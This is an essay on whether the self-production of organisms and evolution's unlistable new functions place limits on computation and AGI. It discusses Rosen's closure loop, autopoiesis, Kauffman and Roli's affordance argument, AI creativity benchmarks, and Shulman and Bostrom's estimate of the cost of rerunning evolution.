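Robert Rosen believed that living things do something no program can. An organism makes the parts that do its work, and those parts make one another, so production forms a closed loop. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen offered a proof that no computer program could model such a loop. His critics have been able to check that proof step by step, which is harder with most versions of the strong argument.

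### How a cell makes itself

Autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela described in the early 1970s, is a similar circle. A bacterium's enzymes turn sugar into building materials, including the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes and their ingredients close enough together to react, and these reactions renew the membrane. The cell replaces its molecules all the time, but the network that produces them stays the same.

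*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) points out that Maturana and Varela, who introduced autopoiesis, defined living things as a kind of machine. In 1974 they published a computer simulation with Ricardo Uribe in which a catalyst on a grid joined particles into links, and the links formed a closed chain that kept the catalyst inside. So autopoiesis did not begin as an argument against computers. Other biologists later argued that every autopoietic system is also a system of Rosen's kind. If they and Rosen are both right, such simulations must leave something out.

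### Rosen's loop

Rosen borrowed the terms "material cause" and "efficient cause" from Aristotle. When a baker makes bread, the flour is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. In physics the efficient cause is a law of nature, and physics doesn't explain where the law came from. Rosen argued that an organism produces its own efficient causes.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his loop in four steps.

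1. *Metabolism.* A set of makers, f, turns food, A, into products, B. In a cell, f consists largely of enzymes. In symbols, f(A) = B.
2. *Repair.* Enzymes wear out, so a second maker, Φ, uses the products to make new ones: Φ(B) = f.
3. *Replication.* Φ wears out too, so a third maker, β, has to renew it: β(f) = Φ. (Rosen's "replication" means renewing the repair system, not having offspring.)
4. *Closure.* Now β needs a maker, which needs another, and so on for ever. Rosen avoids this by letting the products B do the work of β, so that B(f) = Φ. Metabolism already makes B, so every maker now has a maker inside the system.

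Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. It applies only to the makers, since food and energy still come from outside.

The last equation fits real cells poorly. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Φ might correspond to DNA and RNA, but cells don't use enzymes as the raw material for either. To fix this, they would let each maker use whatever ingredients it needs, which leaves the loop intact.

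### The step that carries the proof

Rosen held that in a machine each job belongs to a separate part, a property he called *fractionability*. In his loop, B has two jobs, as a product of metabolism and as the maker of Φ. A machine would therefore need a separate part for each. Metabolism would make only the first part, so something else would have to make the second. That maker would need a maker too, which brings back the endless chain. Since no program can complete an endless chain, Rosen concluded that no program can model the loop.

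The proof therefore depends on fractionability, and ordinary computers seem to be a counterexample. A program can write a file that the computer then runs as a program, so the same string of symbols can be the output of one process and the instructions for another.

Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, attacked the mathematics behind the premise. Rosen claimed that analysing a machine's states always amounts to taking it apart. A lamp that can be red or green and bright or dim has four states, and measuring its colour and brightness shows which one it is in. But colour and brightness are not two pieces of the lamp, each with its own separate set of states. Chu and Ho proved that every system with a finite number of states greater than three can be analysed in ways that don't correspond to taking it apart.

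Rosen also assumed that every machine has one largest model, which contains everything anyone could know about it. Chu and Ho's counterexample is a cellular automaton whose starting pattern makes it work as a Turing machine. Its largest model lists the possible states of every cell. The same list describes an identical grid that starts from a random pattern and almost certainly doesn't work as a Turing machine. So the largest model leaves out whether the grid is a Turing machine.

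Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen's theorem is unproven, though it might still be true. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, had objected that they used the wrong definition of a machine in an earlier paper. A working example of the loop in software would avoid this dispute.

### Three programs that write one another

Mossio and colleagues looked for one in the *lambda calculus*, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. Everything in it is a function, and any function can act on any other, including itself. It can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. Writing fA for "f applied to A", they combined Rosen's equations into one:

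f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Many equations like this one have solutions, even though f appears on both sides, which looks like Rosen's endless chain. The solutions are called *fixed points*, which are values that an operation leaves unchanged. For example, "halve it and add 3" leaves 6 unchanged. The lambda calculus has a general recipe that produces a fixed point for any operation, and here it gives a finite program for f.

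However, a computer trying to evaluate this f would never finish, because it would keep replacing f with the right-hand side of the equation, which itself begins with f. Mossio and colleagues reply that the theory of computation has to include programs that run forever. They accept that Rosen's proof might hold if "computable" covered only programs that always stop.

Even with that restriction, his conclusion doesn't follow, at least for the equations as they stand, because it is easy to write a loop that always stops.

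- B takes anything it is given and writes a program that always outputs that thing.
- f ignores its input and always outputs B.
- Φ ignores its input and always outputs f.

Given the food A, f outputs B. Given B, Φ outputs f. Given f, B outputs Φ, a program that always outputs f. If someone deletes f, B or Φ, the other two can restore it.

This would be a very unrealistic organism, since f produces the same output whatever its input. The example shows that Rosen's equations have computable solutions, but also that the equations alone are far too weak to define life. Mossio and colleagues likewise regard their own solution as proof that solutions exist, and leave others to write three programs that resemble real metabolism, repair and replication.

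In 2013, Derek Gatherer and Vashti Galpin modeled Rosen's system in a way that was closer to chemistry. They used a process algebra, a language for describing many processes that run at once and affect one another. Under some starting conditions and reaction rates, the simulated system settled into a stable state. They did not claim to have formally proved that Rosen's system is computable. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that two of Rosen's claims should be treated differently. Hardly anyone disputes his claim that an organism must make its own catalysts, but researchers disagree about his further claim that nobody can simulate such an organism.

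### Adding time to the loop

Rosen's diagram contains no time, so f, Φ and B all seem to depend on one another at once. In a real cell, the enzymes present this morning make the ones present this afternoon. Tomasz Korbak has argued that Rosen's proof fails once the equations include time. Today's B can then make tomorrow's Φ, so the dependence is no longer circular. Each part still depends on earlier ones, but this chain ends at the origin of life instead of requiring infinitely many parts now.

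In *A Matter of Time* (2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson extend Rosen's work by also accounting for time. They argue that self-production only makes sense as a process in which parts act, decay and return at different speeds, and they describe it as a network of probabilities that depends on the system's history. They use this description to separate self-maintenance from agency, which they say also requires a system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They want researchers to be able to test for such properties in chemical, living and artificial systems, so their work leaves room for artificial agents.

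### Is a simulation a model?

Rosen's defenders have two main answers to the programs. One is that his loop is *impredicative*, meaning that it defines something by reference to a collection that includes the thing itself. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example. Louie and others argued that no program can handle this circularity. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's loop is ordinary recursion, and that impredicative systems can be computable anyway. One such system, System F, has helped computer scientists design programming languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had defended Rosen on these grounds, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

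The other answer, which is harder to dismiss, rests on Rosen's distinction between a model and a simulation. In a model, every maker in the organism, such as an enzyme, must correspond to a maker in the formal system. A Turing machine has only one maker, the head that reads and writes symbols. When a computer simulates a cell, the enzymes become data for the head to work on. On this view, the three programs above only simulate the loop, because the processor is the only maker and none of the programs makes it.

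Mossio and colleagues concede that no computer produces its own reading head by running a program, and that in this sense life is not computable. But this does little to weaken their position. If "model" means something whose makers all make one another, then almost by definition a program on an ordinary computer can't be a model of life. It doesn't follow that a simulation would get anything wrong about how a cell behaves.

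One could also question whether the processor counts as a maker at all. Enzymes work only because molecules obey the laws of physics, and no cell makes those laws. Perhaps a processor is to a program what physics is to a cell. A defender of Rosen can reply that processors wear out and need someone to replace them, while the laws of physics don't. That is a real difference between organisms and software, and it matters most to those who require an artificial system to maintain itself. The three programs are a real instance of texts restoring one another, but not of metabolism.

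### Goals of one's own

Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production and cites the lambda calculus as part of his evidence. He doubts that such a simulation could ever be complete, but his argument against AGI relies mostly on the difference between a cell and a computer.

He takes his account of the cell from the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr. A cell makes chains of protein, which fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Pumps in the membrane control that composition, and these pumps are also folded proteins. DNA specifies the order of the units in each chain, but the folding is a physical process that no code describes. The enzymes that read the DNA are also products of that DNA. So a cell has no boundary between software and hardware, whereas engineers separate the two as cleanly as they can so that one machine can run many programs.

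Jaeger also claims that an organism gets its goals from having to keep producing itself, whereas a program gets its goals from people. He defines general intelligence as including the ability to set one's own goals, and concludes that present kinds of programs cannot have it.

Jaeger thinks that giving the program a robot body doesn't change this. Bishop and Nasuto, whose subject is consciousness, defend a similar point made by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, and a converter calibrated by engineers turns the voltages into numbers, which are all the program handles. But eyes likewise turn light into nerve signals, and the brain receives only those signals. Jaeger grants that perception may involve some encoding, but answers that an animal grows its own eyes while engineers supply the robot's, so his objection to robots is again that they don't make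 themselves.

### Does general intelligence require self-production?

Jaeger's conclusion depends on how he defines general intelligence. He lists seven abilities that make it up and thinks programs can have only reasoning, problem solving and learning, not common sense or the abilities to set goals, cope with ambiguity and find new ways to represent what one knows. Even if Jaeger is right about goals, a system that pursued only its owner's goals could still be AGI in Beckstead's sense, which requires only that it can replace human labour.

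The link between self-production and intelligence is also weak. Bacteria produce themselves but have no general intelligence, so self-production isn't sufficient for it. Self-production may still be necessary, since every general intelligence that we know of is alive, but they all belong to one family tree, which makes them weak evidence for a general rule. People also pursue goals that don't help them survive, such as proving theorems, and some die for a cause. If goals can be independent of survival, self-production may explain how goals first arose without being something every intelligent system needs.

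Jaeger adds that an algorithm can be stored, erased and reloaded without harm, whereas an organism must work constantly to stay in existence. Lenski's bacteria challenge this claim because they do no work while frozen. But they must start maintaining themselves again once they thaw, which a reloaded program does not have to do.

Engineers choose to separate software from hardware, and evolution in electronics can undo that separation. Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects in one particular chip. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe later experiments in which researchers evolved robot controllers directly on a chip of adjustable transistors. The controllers worked much worse on another chip, or even on a different part of the same one, and algorithms meant to do the same thing failed to reproduce the behaviour. These experiments show that artificial systems can be as entangled with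 their material as Jaeger says organisms are, although the controllers didn't make themselves. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suspect that no algorithm could capture how the controllers work. That is possible, but researchers may not have measured the chips in enough detail.

Jaeger also makes a testable prediction: he expects programs to fall short of humans wherever problems are ambiguous or ill-defined. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, which fits his prediction, though more training might close the gap. He also wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, but current language models can explain a pun, which seems to count against him. He could call this mimicry. But if no performance, however good, would count as more than mimicry, then his argument is about what programs are and implies no limit on what they can do.

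### What the Church–Turing thesis establishes

Supporters of machine intelligence often appeal to the *Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules. When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who did this for a living. The thesis can't be proved, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that very different definitions of calculation, including Turing machines, the lambda calculus and cellular automata, allow exactly the same calculations.

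If the Church-Turing thesis is right, no new programming language will let a computer calculate something that was uncomputable before. But the thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by following rules, not about cells, and Jaeger is right that it doesn't imply that all of nature is computable.

Deutsch made that further claim separately, in 1985. His principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Muendel relies on this principle. If it is true, a computer could simulate a whole organism, including its repairs and its behaviour. Rosen would then be wrong if he meant that some of that behaviour must be beyond any program. The principle doesn't imply that the simulated organism would be alive, and it doesn't specify how to write the program or how long it would take to run.

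Jaeger objects that Deutsch's principle would require every physical process to have symbolic content, and that symbols need a living being to give them meaning. But the principle seems to require less than that. Astronomers can compute a planet's path without supposing that the planet contains symbols. To refute the principle, someone would have to find a physical process that no computer could simulate.

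Mossio and colleagues defend the computability of Rosen's loop, but they suggest that a full model of a living thing may be uncomputable because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so a computer that rounds its numbers soon departs from the real course of events. But a simulated storm can depart from the real one and still be realistic, and a simulated cell might likewise differ from any particular cell and still do what cells do. Whether it would is an open question, since Mossio and colleagues warn that step-by-step simulations of chaos can behave differently from the continuous originals.

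### Is there something in life that no program can capture?

In 2026, people who study life and mind still disagree about whether the self-production of organisms is beyond any program. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find that even the followers of Maturana and Varela are divided, with some insisting that living processes are not computation and others comfortable describing them that way. Some of the disagreement is over what "computation" means. *Computation as Organisation* (Witte, 2026) defines it as the way an organised system keeps or restores its own structure over time, so an error is a failure to maintain that structure and not a wrong output. A cell computes by staying alive under this definition, but the definition leaves open whether a digital program could do what the cell does.

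Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands propose that organisms may use some physical process that is not computable. Their main reason is agency. They argue that if a fixed mechanism determines everything an organism does, then nothing in the organism ever really decides, and our experience of deciding must be false. They take radioactive decay as a likely example of a process that no algorithm can predict, and suggest that organisms may exploit small disruptions of that kind.

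Many philosophers would reject the first step, because they think a decision can be real even if its causes determined it. Unpredictability wouldn't obviously help. A person whose choices depended on a decaying atom would be harder to predict but no more in control, and engineers can already make a computer unpredictable in the same way by connecting it to a radioactive source. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands admit that the disruptions would have to be very small, since larger ones would destroy the order that keeps an organism alive. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that undecidability exists outside mathematics, because every proof of it for a physical system assumes something infinite. They offer the idea as a conjecture, and nobody has found an organism that depends on an uncomputable process.

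## Does it matter that evolution's new functions cannot be listed in advance?

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, start their version of the strong argument from organs that have changed their use, and it doesn't need an uncomputable process inside the organism. They describe how the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish stay at one depth without swimming, probably evolved from a lung. Water got into the lung, and the mix of air and water could help the fish control how it floated. Feathers kept animals warm before any feathered animal flew, and some proteins in the lens of the eye began as enzymes.

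Biologists call this *exaptation*, the use of an existing feature for a new function. Kauffman and Roli describe it using the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance*, a use or opportunity that an object or environment offers a particular agent, as a step offers a person a way to climb. The lung offered a way to control buoyancy, and natural selection favored that use. Kauffman and Roli claim that nobody can say in advance what such new functions will be.

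### From a screwdriver to a limit on machines

Kauffman and Roli supply the first three steps of the argument, and Roli and colleagues extend it to AI.

1. People can use a screwdriver to turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, if they tie it to a stick, spear a fish. They could then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Nobody can say how many uses there are, and new ones appear as the world changes. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical circuit.
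2. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts.
3. So the uses don't form a set in the mathematical sense. Nearly all of mathematics rests on sets, so no ordinary mathematical theory can describe how new functions arise in evolution.
4. An algorithm works with a fixed scheme of objects, properties and relations, its *ontology*. It can only combine these, as a child combines Lego bricks. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape the bricks in ways that no list of bricks covers.
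5. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use. Organisms can, because they have goals of their own and things matter to them. AGI and open-ended evolution are therefore impossible in today's kind of computer.

### Do the uses form a set?

Step 1 is hard to deny, partly because the number of uses depends on how finely one divides them. Opening a tin of blue paint and opening a tin of red paint could count as one use or two.

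Step 3 doesn't follow, however. A set doesn't need a natural order, and mathematicians work with sets whose members they can't list. One example is the set of even numbers above 2 that are not the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody knows whether any such number exists, but the set is well defined.

Kauffman and Roli object that sets are identical only if they have the same members, and that nobody can prove whether two objects have the same uses. But that rule defines when two sets are identical, whether or not anyone can prove that they are. They also argue that no object has zero uses, so there is no empty set from which to build the numbers. If no object has zero uses, though, the set of objects with zero uses is the empty set.

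Their argument is stronger if they mean that "use" is too vague to determine what belongs in the set. But people can model hair loss mathematically even though "bald" is also vague.

Both reviewers of *The World Is Not a Theorem* liked the paper, but one pointed out that it rules out only mathematics based on sets, and the other suggested alternatives such as the category theory that Rosen used. In their answers, which the journal published with the reviews, Kauffman and Roli accept that new kinds of mathematics might work.

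One reviewer also asked whether the obstacle lies in the world or only in what people can know. The positions and motions of all an organism's molecules might, in principle, describe everything it could do, even if nobody could do the calculation. Kauffman and Roli replied that the obstacle is in the world, because possibilities are part of the world. But in the paper, they answer a similar objection by saying they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". If the impossibility is only human, it limits what people can predict but implies nothing about what a program can do.

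The step from lists to algorithms has a deeper problem. Kauffman and Roli calculate that there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 units. Even if every particle in the universe made a new one at the shortest interval physics recognises, making each of them once would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (They give 10³⁷, which doesn't match their other figures.) But this calculation treats the possible proteins as a definite set with a known size, whereas nobody can list everything each protein might be good for.

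Evolution doesn't need that second list, because neither mutation nor selection uses a description of what a protein does. A program that varies sequences and keeps those that do better doesn't need the list either.

### Can a program find a use that nobody listed?

Programs often produce things that nobody had listed, such as AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications. Roli and colleagues would call this a new combination of elements already in the program's scheme. Machines connected to the physical world are harder for them to explain this way. Thompson's program handled only strings of bits and their scores, but the circuit it evolved relied on physical effects between unconnected cells, which the program could not represent.

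An experiment from 2002 is an even closer parallel to the swim bladder. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. One of their circuits worked as a radio receiver instead. It used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, a function nobody had specified in the program, and picked up a wave from nearby computers.

Roli and colleagues argue that giving a robot sensors doesn't help, using the example of a robot that has to open a coconut. Its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. While moving about at random, the robot might hit the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that these properties matter and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If the task takes several such steps, and none of them brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

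This difficulty is real, and Valiant's theory describes it precisely, but organisms face it too. Lenski's bacteria had plenty of citrate available for more than 30,000 generations before any of them used it.

Roli and colleagues also concede that a program could deduce how to open the coconut from three facts: the engine block has hard, sharp corners, breakable things break when they hit such corners, and coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovery, because the answer was already implicit in the facts. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block for the first time probably relies on much the same facts. If deduction from general knowledge doesn't count as discovery, people discover new uses less often than Roli and colleagues assume.

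They would probably answer that in all these cases the program's scheme of representation never changes. They argue this about neural networks, which learn patterns that nobody wrote down. In their view, the designers still fix the ontology implicitly by choosing the variables and the measure of success.

But a fixed scheme at the lowest level may leave much undetermined at higher levels, as the genetic code does. A screen with a fixed number of pixels and colours, for example, can show a picture of a machine that nobody has invented yet.

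The argument seems to describe organisms by what their parts do, so the swim bladder counts as new, but programs by their symbols, so nothing in them ever does. Tierra's parasites had a new way of life if we describe them by what they did, and the fish is only old parts in a new arrangement if we describe it by its atoms. Roli and colleagues say that Avida's programs can use a "new" food only because the designers gave it the property of being food. By the same reasoning, Lenski's bacteria could eat citrate only because its chemistry already made it a source of energy.

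One part of the argument holds despite this objection. A real screwdriver conducts electricity whether or not anyone has thought about it, but a simulated one has only the properties its programmers gave it and whatever follows from them. If they specified only that it turns screws, it will never short a circuit. Designers who build a simulated world from objects with listed uses will therefore limit what can evolve there. They could avoid this by specifying more basic properties, from which unlisted uses can follow, or by running the search on real materials, as Thompson did.

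### What matters in a large world

Jaeger and colleagues make a related claim about what an agent must do before it can reason. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because the rules settle which moves are possible and what counts as winning. Someone who walks into a smoky kitchen is in a large world. There are countless facts about the room, from the colour of the tiles to the position of the pan, and most of them don't matter. Some that do matter may be out of sight.

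Jaeger and colleagues think an organism has to turn an ill-defined problem like this into a well-defined one before it can apply any rules. They call this *relevance realization* and hold that every organism does it, including bacteria. In the abstract of a talk on the subject, Jaeger states that the process "is not amenable to algorithmic solutions".

The claim is plausible because a program that needs a rule to pick out the relevant facts also needs some way to tell which rule is relevant, and so on.

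In living things, the regress ends in evolutionary history. A bacterium has receptors for some chemicals and not others because ancestors with those receptors left more descendants, so it doesn't have to work out which chemicals matter. Training does something similar for a language model by adjusting its weights. Neither process is sure to pick out what matters. Moths, for example, still fly around lamps. So the regress may show that no rule can always find the relevant facts, but organisms can't always find them either.

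History also matters in Roli and colleagues' account of agency. They say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that nothing it does comes from the "historicity of internal organization". Some readers disputed this online, saying that a language model has plenty of such history in its trained weights and in the long text it may be working from. They have a point, because two models with different training can answer the same question differently.

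Roli and colleagues could reply that people chose the training. That would be an objection that programs don't set their own goals, which is separate from the claim about new uses. People also chose the goal for Bird and Layzell's circuit, and it still used a circuit board in a new way.

### Unpredictable is not the same as uncomputable

Even if nobody can foresee what evolution will produce, it doesn't follow that no program could produce it. Roli and colleagues themselves reject this kind of inference when they discuss AI, pointing out that a program can follow an algorithm at every step and still be impossible to predict except by running it.

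Turing proved that no program can always predict whether another will stop, which shows how far this unpredictability can go. Suppose someone writes a program, F, to forecast whether any program will stop. Someone else can then write a program, D, that works as follows.

1. D runs F on D's own code.
2. If F forecasts that D will stop, D repeats a pointless instruction for ever.
3. If F forecasts that D will run for ever, D stops.

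Whichever forecast F makes about D is wrong, and F also fails if it never makes one. The same argument applies to any forecasting program, so computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop *undecidable*. The general forecast is uncomputable, but D is completely specified and an ordinary computer can run it.

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) apply this idea to evolution by treating an evolving system as a program that moves from state to state. A state counts as adapted if a short program can compute the environment from it. They call evolution strongly open-ended if complexity keeps rising without falling much. Their measures of complexity give low values to random strings as well as to regular ones, so a system can't score well by producing noise.

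They prove that if a computable system evolves in this way, no program can list the times at which its adapted states will appear. If a program could list them, anyone could specify the millionth adapted state by giving that program, the rules of the system, its environment and the number one million. The ten-millionth state would need the same description with a different number. Since the structure in the description would never grow, the complexity of the states couldn't keep rising as strong open-endedness requires.

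On this account, we should expect open-ended evolution inside a computer to produce adaptations that nobody can list in advance. The lack of a list is therefore not evidence that evolution can't happen in a computer.

However, the theorem doesn't show that such a system exists. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' example would have to solve Turing's halting problem, so no computer could run it. They also assume infinitely many possible states. A real computer has a finite memory, so a program that runs on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

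*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* looks for related effects in a system that does run on a computer. Each network has 100 nodes that are either on or off, and a rule sets each node's next state based on the nodes connected to it. The researchers generated 1,000 networks at each of several connection levels and ran each network for a million steps. They measured how much a network kept settling into different repeating patterns. Over a long run, a network scores close to zero if it stays in one pattern or if it keeps changing and never repeats.

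Ordinary networks scored close to zero at every level of connectivity. When all the nodes updated together, networks that occasionally switched at random between sets of rules did best at low to medium connectivity. That advantage disappeared in networks with uneven connections and a random updating order. In both kinds of network, context-dependent rules did best at high connectivity. Mutating the rules at random worked badly throughout.

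The researchers describe the successful mechanisms as close to undecidability, but the connection is loose because a network of 100 nodes has a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle work out which ones it can reach. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they fixed the nodes and possible states beforehand, the measure can't by itself capture evolution in which new kinds of variable become important. Kauffman and Roli would stress this limit. The measure also doesn't show whether a new pattern is useful.

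### How well do AI systems find new uses for objects?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems on the ability that Roli and colleagues say they lack. Some tests require only ideas. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) asked models for unusual uses of 16 common objects and told them that the ideas could be silly or impractical. This measures originality, but not whether a model can identify which uses would work.

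Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *CreativityBench*, using about 14,000 household problems. They had the language model GPT-5.2 describe about 3,800 objects, their parts and what each part could do. They then chose an unusual use and had GPT-5.2 write a problem for which that use was the best answer. The model being tested received the problem and a description of every object in the scene, including three to twelve distractors. It had to choose an object and one of its parts, then explain how to use that part.

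| Model | Right object (%) | Right object and part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of all ten models | 51.5 | 19.1 |

The objects have about seven parts each, so a random guess would find the right object and part about 1–4% of the time. The models clearly did better than that, but they usually failed. They did worse when the use was rare and when there were more distracting objects. Distracting objects with uses similar to the right one made the problems easier, perhaps because they gave clues about what to look for.

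In another experiment, on a tenth of the problems, models had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving them all at once. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 7.0%. Most models looked at only a few objects before answering, and when they got both object and part wrong, they had often never looked at the right object. This fits Jaeger and colleagues' view that deciding what to attend to is the hard part, though it doesn't rule out a better program doing it.

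The low scores may also partly reflect the answer key. GPT-5.2 helped write the key but chose the key's answers less than a fifth of the time. Each problem counts only one part of one object as correct, which is odd for a test based on the idea that objects have many uses. Qian and colleagues had another language model compare the wrong answers with the official ones, and it chose the official ones more than 95% of the time. But they also gave it the reasons for the official answers, which may have influenced it. Comparing models with organisms would also require knowing how people score on the same problems.

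In a second test, described in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave models 333 problems with AI-generated images of a scene, its objects and their parts. The models had to decide what to inspect before they answered. Even the best got fewer than 25% right, and common mistakes included overlooking the decisive part and imagining properties that the picture didn't show. The team then trained open models on examples of careful inspection, using a separate set of 868 problems. In the best case, this more than doubled the score, so at least some of the weakness came from how the models had been trained.

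A perfect score on either test would not refute Roli and colleagues' argument, because in both tests the researchers had described every object, part and use beforehand. To test the argument, researchers would need to give a robot real objects and a problem, and leave it to find properties that nobody had described.

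## Could evolution be rerun on a computer, and at what cost?

Evolution produced people, who can pick up an unfamiliar object and work out a new use for it. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that AGI can't be extremely hard to make, since engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. If they are right, it may not matter that nobody can list beforehand the new functions that evolution will produce.

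### If evolution did it, engineers can

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air could fly long before people built a machine that did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the version that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2010.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
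2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

There are two ways to support step 2. Evolution's success might show that workable designs for intelligence are common enough for engineers to find one by their own methods. That would take ingenuity, and evolution gives no evidence of how ingenious engineers are. Or engineers might run evolution's method on fast computers, which would take a great deal of computing power. Either way, the argument assumes that producing intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution.

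### How lucky was the Earth?

Intelligence evolved on Earth, the one planet whose history people know well, but that does not show that the assumption is safe. Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves would live on a planet where it had evolved, whether it evolves on most planets with life or needs so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*.

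Whether we can still infer anything from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose the number of people who exist is set by a fair coin toss. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
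- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the first factor, so heads and tails are equally likely.

If we use only the self-sampling assumption, our existence can't show whether intelligence evolves easily, because all observers find that it evolved. If we add the self-indication assumption, and thought beforehand that intelligence was equally likely to evolve easily or rarely, then it becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that it evolves easily. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that factor.

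Self-indication would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it is suspicious that a principle of probability could settle a question about biology with so little biological evidence. It also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many people like us exist, we should be certain that they do. It is safer to look for evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

### What other animals and the Earth's age can show

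Observers will always find that everything necessary for their own evolution happened at least once, however unlikely it was. Their existence doesn't require it to have happened twice, so cases in which different lineages independently evolved the same ability are informative about how likely that ability is to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lineages separated from ours long ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So it is probably not very hard for evolution to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

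This evidence has two gaps. First, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so nervous systems may have needed great luck to evolve. Second, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though people may have driven out any rivals.

The timing of evolution gives a further clue. Call a step *hard* if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, of which 1.1 billion remain, so intelligence appeared after about 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it appears this early is

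0.8ⁿ

That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, and about one in five billion for a hundred. The path to human intelligence therefore probably included only a few hard steps. Probably at most one of them occurred in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated, which is consistent with Deutsch's guess that a single idea may be enough.

But a few hard steps can make intelligence extremely rare. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock takes a million years to pick on average, the people who succeed will have opened it in about 12 to 18 minutes, because anyone who took much longer would have run out of time. Similarly, an evolutionary step that almost never happens will seem to have taken a reasonable time on every planet where intelligent life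 evolved to measure it.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. That seems right, especially because engineers can start with artificial neurons instead of repeating evolution from the origin of life. Any luck early in evolution therefore matters only if real neurons have some important property that artificial ones lack.

### How much computation did evolution do?

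To estimate how much computing it would take to copy evolution's method, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because they think the insights most useful for AI lie in nervous systems. They ignore the far more numerous bacteria, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10²⁴ in total.
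2. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Before farming, all the people on Earth together had fewer than 10¹⁸, less than a ten-millionth of that.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Fitting a billion years into one year of computing means simulating a billion times as many neurons at once, or 10³⁴.
4. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. The most detailed models take about 10 billion, and models that treat groups of neurons as units may need only one per neuron.

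Multiplying these numbers gives between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. Shulman and Bostrom give a lower end of 10³¹, which is a thousand times smaller, but the figures they list don't account for the difference. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years.

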